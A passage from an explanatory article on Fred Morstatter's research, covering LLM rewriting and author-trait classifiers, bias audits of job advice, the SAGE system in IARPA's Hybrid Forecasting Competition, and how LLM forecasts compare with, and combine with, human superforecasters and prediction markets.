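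The team found stronger evidence in an experiment in which GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrote texts that people had written before ChatGPT existed. Rewriting usually preserved the meaning but reduced variation in the texts' complexity, by 21% to 50% according to the team's summary. One exception was that variation rose when Llama 3 corrected the syntax and grammar of abstracts.

Rewriting also made authors' traits harder to infer. The team trained classifiers to predict traits such as age, personality and political party from the original texts, then ran them on the rewritten ones. The classifiers' F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and counts both missed cases and false alarms, fell by about 0.06 on average. This drop is significant because the classifiers were not far above chance to begin with. For political party, the score fell from 0.664 to 0.591, where random guessing gives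 0.490, so the classifiers lost about 40% of their advantage over guessing. For age, they lost about 85%.

The classifiers' errors on rewritten texts also skewed toward predicting that the writer was older, male or a Democrat. Morstatter's COVID-19 studies inferred users' politics partly from the text of their tweets, and the same method might now count some Republicans who write with an LLM as Democrats. Retraining the classifiers on rewritten text might recover some of the lost accuracy, because they were trained only on unedited writing.

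Other researchers use LLMs to produce whole training sets. Arizona State University lists two 2026 papers on this by Bohan Jiang, Morstatter, Huan Liu and others: *On Causal and Anticausal LLM-Based Data Synthesis* (February) and *On the Role of Anticausal Direction in LLM-based Data Synthesis* (August). In machine learning, a causal task predicts an effect from its cause, while an anticausal task infers the cause from the effect, such as a disease from its symptoms.

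Other teams have studied cause and effect in synthetic data. In *A Technical Exploration of Causal Inference with Hybrid LLM Synthetic Data*, Kim, Xu and Lin (2025) found that generated tables could support accurate predictions while badly misestimating the effect of a treatment. A hospital could use such data to predict who will recover and still be wrong about which drug helps. Cheng, Dai and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *CasualSynth* by setting the causal structure first, letting the LLM write only the text around it, and then checking the text against the structure. With 70-billion-parameter models, their method could turn more than 96% of the cases in three tests into text that kept to the structure.

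### Whether the gaps show harm, and whether they last

One argument against treating the job audit as proof of harm is that it involved no real job applicants. The prompts left out skills and experience, so the model had almost nothing to go on except nationality and gender. A recruiter would supply a CV, and its details might outweigh both. Salinas and colleagues acknowledge that bias may differ in other tasks and with other wordings. They also cite criticism of template tests by Blodgett and colleagues (2021), who found unnatural phrasing and irrelevant stereotypes in such benchmarks, and Seshadri and colleagues (2022), who showed that minor edits can change the measured bias considerably.

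People also use chatbots to get job ideas. A Mexican engineer who doesn't mention her qualifications may get a list without engineering jobs, while an Indian engineer who asks the same question gets one that includes them. The audit is good evidence of such unequal advice, but much weaker evidence about hiring. Studying hiring would require tests with realistic CVs and, ideally, records of whom employers chose.

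The audit suggests leaving demographic details out of prompts as a remedy, but this will not help much if the model can infer them from other information, a limit the survey had already described. A postcode can act as a proxy for race in a loan application, and a name or a foreign university can reveal nationality in a CV.

Another problem is that the tested models are old. The job audit and the prompt study used models from 2023, and even the writing study, published in 2026, used GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro. Far more capable models have since replaced them, so the studies' exact figures should not be applied to current systems. It is also hard to guess whether newer models are more or less biased. Larger models were steadier in the prompt study, but ChatGPT showed more bias by nationality than LLaMA, and spaCy's update widened its gender gap.

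Auditing newer models can settle this better than arguing from older ones. Salinas and colleagues published their code, so others can put the same questions to a current model. They also warned that developers could tune models to do well on particular templates, so a repeat audit would need new wordings alongside the original three.

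## Research on combining human and machine forecasts

Morstatter and his co-authors argue that people and machines forecast better together than people do alone. Combining their forecasts into one probability is called hybrid forecasting. He told Mesch (2020), in *It's Not Magic, It's Science*, that humans have "one side of the coin" and machines have the other. A statistical model can process thousands of past prices but needs historical data to learn from, while a person can read the news and judge an event that has never happened before. If people and models make errors on different questions, combining their forecasts should cancel some of those errors.

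IARPA began its Hybrid Forecasting Competition (HFC) in 2017 to test systems that combine human and machine forecasts. An earlier IARPA programme had shown that carefully combined forecasts from crowds of non-experts can predict world events well, so hybrid systems had a strong baseline to improve on. The ISI team, led by Galstyan, built a system called SAGE (Synergistic Anticipation of Geopolitical Events) and became one of two finalists.

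HFC measured accuracy with the Brier score. Each possible answer is counted as 1 if it came true and 0 if it did not, and the score is the sum of the squared differences between these values and the forecast probabilities. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% "yes" and 30% "no" scores 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18 if the answer is yes, and 0.49 + 0.49 = 0.98 if it is no. A 50/50 forecast always scores 0.5, a perfect one scores 0 and the worst possible scores 2.

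Forecasters get the best expected score, which is the lowest, by reporting the probability they actually believe. A forecaster who believes "yes" is 70% likely and reports 70% expects to score 0.7 × 0.18 + 0.3 × 0.98 = 0.42. Reporting 90% would worsen the expected score to 0.50. HFC averaged each question's score over every day the question was open, so being right early also improved the score.

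### How SAGE works

SAGE's questions were multiple-choice. Morstatter, Galstyan and colleagues (2019), in *SAGE*, give two examples: which of three ranges would include the closing value of Japan's Nikkei 225 share index on 11 January 2019, and whether Pakistan would carry out or suffer an acknowledged military attack before 1 February.

About 45% of the questions in the main trial concerned a single series of numbers, such as a share index. For these, SAGE found the data and ran a time-series model, usually ARIMA, which projects a series from its own recent values and past errors. SAGE then used the projection's range of uncertainty to calculate the probability that the value would fall within each answer's limits. The best of the 28 models the team tried was an average of ARIMA and another simple method, which clearly beat a neural network, according to Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues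 (2023) in *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events*. One reason is that new datasets sometimes arrived only hours before a question opened, leaving no time to tune a complicated model.

Questions like the one on Pakistan had no such series. SAGE could use a database of political events to show forecasters how often similar events had occurred, but the team's models either covered very few of these questions or were inaccurate.

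The team randomly divided its forecasters into three groups, which it called conditions:

- Condition B saw news articles and, where data existed, a chart of past values.
- Condition C saw the same chart with ARIMA's prediction added.
- Condition D could also change the model, the period of data it used and the prediction itself. Earlier research had found that people distrust algorithms less when they can adjust them.

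SAGE then combined everyone's forecasts. It kept only the most recent 40% of forecasts on each question and gave the older ones among them less weight. It gave more weight to people who had good track records, revised their forecasts often and in small steps, or wrote longer, better-sourced explanations. Individuals tend to be overconfident, so SAGE moved their forecasts away from 0% and 100%. The average of a crowd tends to be too cautious, so it moved the combined forecast closer to 0% or 100%.

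Machine forecasts were added last. In the most accurate version, a model had the same weight as eight forecasters of average skill on time-series questions and four on other questions. The model therefore has the most influence on questions that few people have answered. For example, if the model gives an event in a time-series question a 70% chance and every human gives it 40%, a simple weighted average is (8 × 70 + 4 × 40) / 12 = 60% with 4 humans of average skill, and (8 × 70 + 40 × 40) / 48 = 45% with 40.

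### The 2019 trial

The main test ran from April to November 2019 and covered 398 questions. SAGE had 547 forecasters, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace and paid $20 a week for at least five forecasts. A control group of 538 people from the same pool used a different platform, run by HFC's evaluators, that showed no charts or model predictions.

SAGE won, with its best official method scoring 0.3065 against 0.3398 for the best control method, an improvement of about 10%. The difference was small, about an eighth of a standard deviation. Both methods were picked as the best of many after the results were in, so their scores make them look somewhat better than they were.

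It is much less clear that the machine forecasts produced the gap of 0.0333. Benjamin and colleagues reanalyzed the data and found that applying SAGE's method of combining human forecasts to the control group alone accounted for about 31% of the gap. Applying it to both groups' forecasts together accounted for about 97%, and adding the machine forecasts accounted for only the remaining 3%.

SAGE's best method used the control group's forecasts as well as its own, so the headline result compares a crowd of 1,085 people with one of 538 and is weak evidence for hybrid forecasting. However, the 97% is not a purely human contribution, because about two thirds of SAGE's forecasters, those in conditions C and D, could see model predictions on many questions.

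Comparisons within SAGE are fairer. On questions that the team's strongest model covered, the combined forecasts of people who could see machine predictions scored 6% better than those of people who could not. Including the model's own forecast in the combination improved scores by another 2% to 3%. Neither effect was statistically significant on its own.

The results for individuals were mixed. Benjamin and colleagues adjusted the scores in this table for each question's difficulty, so 0 is average and negative numbers are better. A quarter of scores were at least as good as the figure in the last column.

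| Group | Forecasters | Mean | Median | Best quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 538 | −0.021 | −0.259 | −0.486 |
| B: charts | 190 | 0.051 | −0.156 | −0.472 |
| C: charts and predictions | 158 | 0.039 | −0.198 | −0.537 |
| D: adjustable predictions | 199 | 0.002 | −0.196 | −0.508 |

The control group had the best mean and median scores. Conditions C and D were ahead only in the best quarter, and the team concluded that model predictions help skilled forecasters but not average ones. The spread of scores could also explain this result, since scores varied more in condition C than in any other group, and a wider spread improves the best quarter even if skill plays no role. Identifying skilled forecasters before the trial and comparing them across conditions would separate the two explanations. The adjustable features in condition D made little difference because people rarely used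 them.

The best support for the coin comparison comes from 153 questions on which the team compared people and models directly. The top models beat the average forecaster and came close to the best human-only aggregate. Yet the correlation between the scores of the best model and that aggregate was only 0.3, so they often did badly on different questions, which is when combining forecasts should help. However, the team found no type of question on which one consistently beat the other, so it was hard to know in advance which to trust.

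Benjamin and colleagues accept that the gains were "consistent, but modest", but argue that the main benefit is covering more questions with the same number of people. When they removed forecasters at random to simulate spreading the same crowd over more questions, aggregates that included machine forecasts lost less accuracy than those without them.

They also simulated dropping weak forecasters and limiting the number of forecasts on popular questions. This improved the score from 0.397 to 0.375 while using 38% of the forecasts. The approach is useful, but it works by managing people better and would not need machine forecasts.

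The competition's rules may also have made the machine forecasts less accurate, because they barred the team from tuning models by hand. Poor data caused most of the bad machine forecasts, and the team concluded that it should have covered fewer questions and checked the data more carefully.

### From time series to language models

SAGE's models could use numbers but not news reports, which left more than half of its questions largely to people. In 2020, Morstatter, Galstyan and others at USC released ForecastQA, a dataset that was an early attempt to address this limitation. It treats forecasting as a question-answering task in which a model predicts an event from text.

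Lee, Ahrabian and colleagues, including Morstatter, tested whether an LLM could predict future facts without being trained for the task (*Temporal Knowledge Graph Forecasting Without Knowledge Using In-Context Learning*, 2023). They wrote each fact as a subject, a relation, an object and a date, such as "Super Bowl, champion, Los Angeles, 2022". They gave the model up to 100 past facts and asked it to fill in the missing object for a later date.

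GPT-NeoX, an open model with 20 billion parameters, did about as well as the median of several models built and trained for the task. Its rate of correct first choices ranged from 3.6% below that median to 1.5% above it, depending on the dataset. It beat simple rules, such as picking the most frequent or most recent answer, by 10% to 28%.

More surprisingly, replacing every name with a number barely changed the results. The LLM could continue the pattern without information about what the Super Bowl was, so on this task it worked much like SAGE's time-series models. The study did not compare it with human forecasters.

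Matching the median also left room for improvement. One dataset covered violence in Cabo Delgado, the centre of the Mozambican insurgency mentioned in Morstatter's ISI profile. On that dataset, GPT-NeoX's first choice was right 32% of the time, compared with 45% for the best trained model.

### Models against a market

Morstatter returned to human judgment in a study of the November 2024 US elections. He, the economist Rajiv Sethi and others compared three statistical models with Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on events. The models came from FiveThirtyEight, the *Economist* and Nate Silver's Silver Bulletin. The races included the presidency, fifteen competitive states, eleven Senate seats and thirteen House seats.

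In *Political Prediction and the Wisdom of Crowds*, Sethi, Seager and colleagues (2025) evaluated models by imagining a trader who believes a model and bets accordingly. If the model gives a candidate a 70% chance and a contract paying $1 if that candidate wins costs 60 cents, the trader buys it. A model that contains information the market price does not should make its trader money. The team did not rely on the Brier score because, they argue, it can reward a flawed model whose forecasts swing too far, as long as they swing towards the eventual winner.

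None of the three models beat the market on the presidency, but some beat it convincingly in less visible races. One likely reason is that a presidential race attracts many bettors, who quickly use whatever information the models contain, while a House race attracts few.

The statistician Andrew Gelman, who worked on the *Economist*'s model, raised two objections in a blog post also titled *Political Prediction and the Wisdom of Crowds*. He wrote that one national election is a sample of one, and that changing one modelling choice could have changed the ranking. He expects markets to do better with one-off news, such as Joe Biden's withdrawal, and models to do better with new polls, which is close to Morstatter's view. But bettors read the models' forecasts, so the market already partly combined human and machine forecasts.

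### Whether people still add value

Machines can now read the news and reason about it, which they could not do when Morstatter made his remark in 2020. This raises the question of whether human forecasters still add anything to machine forecasts.

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. Its Brier scores range from 0 to 1, a scale half as wide as SAGE's. In 2025 the best LLM, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101 and the superforecasters scored 0.081, according to the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*. A later update, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, projected that AI would match the superforecasters in November 2026.

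AI systems had probably matched superforecasters on ForecastBench by July. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* lists several systems whose accuracy is statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters'. The leading system, from Cassi AI, ranked above them on questions drawn from prediction markets, which often concern one-off events. However, the superforecasters last made forecasts for the benchmark in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for differences in question difficulty.

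Tournaments run by the forecasting platform Metaculus avoid this problem because people and bots answer the same questions at the same time. A team of ten professional forecasters competes with a team of the ten best bots. A negative score means that the bots did worse:

| Tournament | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
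| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Metaculus found that the spring 2026 gap was too small to distinguish from chance, and *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) found the same for summer. The best individuals are still human, but their lead is shrinking. Professionals took nine of the top ten places in spring and six in summer. In August 2026 Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, withdrew his view of a year earlier that LLMs could not compete with the best people, in *Tetlock Among the Machines*.

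Sceptics reply that the AI systems borrow from people. On ForecastBench's market questions, systems can see the market price, which summarises human forecasts. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the outcome, but an independent calculation in Dominus's *The Copier Line* (2026) supports its concern. As of 11 August, none of 527 forecasters on the benchmark had demonstrably beaten the price. The 527 include the superforecasters, so the finding weakens the claim that AI has its own insight but does not show that people have more. Metaculus hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots, so its results are harder to explain by copying.

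All these rankings test whether a machine can replace a person. Hybrid forecasting depends on a different question, whether combining two forecasts reduces the error. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, show why the two questions can have different answers. Let g be an existing forecast from a market, a crowd or a statistical model, and let f be the LLM's forecast. The combined forecast is g + λd, where d = f − g is the disagreement between them and λ is the weight given to it. If e is the existing forecast's error (g minus the outcome, 1 or 0), the best weight is λ = −E[de] / E[d²], where E is the average over many questions.

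Suppose a market consistently gives a 70% chance to events that happen 67% of the time, and an LLM gives them 55%. The market is 3 points too high and the LLM is 12 points too low, so giving the LLM a weight of 0.2 brings the combined forecast to the correct 67% (70 − 0.2 × 15).

Tiwari and colleagues tested this on 4,974 questions with four open models. The best LLM's Brier score was 25% worse than the existing forecasts' score, yet combining the two improved those forecasts by 3.35%. The LLMs received an average weight of 0.20 in the quarter of markets and crowds with the fewest participants, but only 0.03 in the quarter with the most. The finding that machines add most where few people are forecasting supports the SAGE team's argument about scale and fits the election result.

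Showing the LLM the existing forecast made it more accurate but roughly halved what it added to the combined forecast, because its answers moved closer to the forecast it had seen. In conditions C and D, SAGE showed people the machine's prediction before they made their own. If people respond as the LLM did, a hybrid system should collect their forecasts before showing them the machine's. SAGE's 6% gain from showing predictions is evidence against this, but it was not statistically significant.

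These results may not hold for the best current systems. Tiwari and colleagues used older LLMs that could not search for news, and they generated the forecasts after the events, so some of the answers may have leaked. A separate test on 1,173 questions from 2026 also showed a gain, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no gain at all.

People may keep an advantage on some kinds of question. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that AI now equals or beats top humans on ordinary questions, but experts he consulted think it is still worse than top superforecasters on conditional ones, such as how an election result would affect the economy. Combining human and machine forecasts may not help much on questions about AI progress, because averaging doesn't correct a mistake that both make. In summer 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving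 one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and it went on to do so.

The most direct test would give a leading AI system and a group of skilled people the same new questions, keep their forecasts separate, and check whether adding the human forecasts improves the AI system's. HFC's control group had only people, so a test today would also need a machine-only control group.
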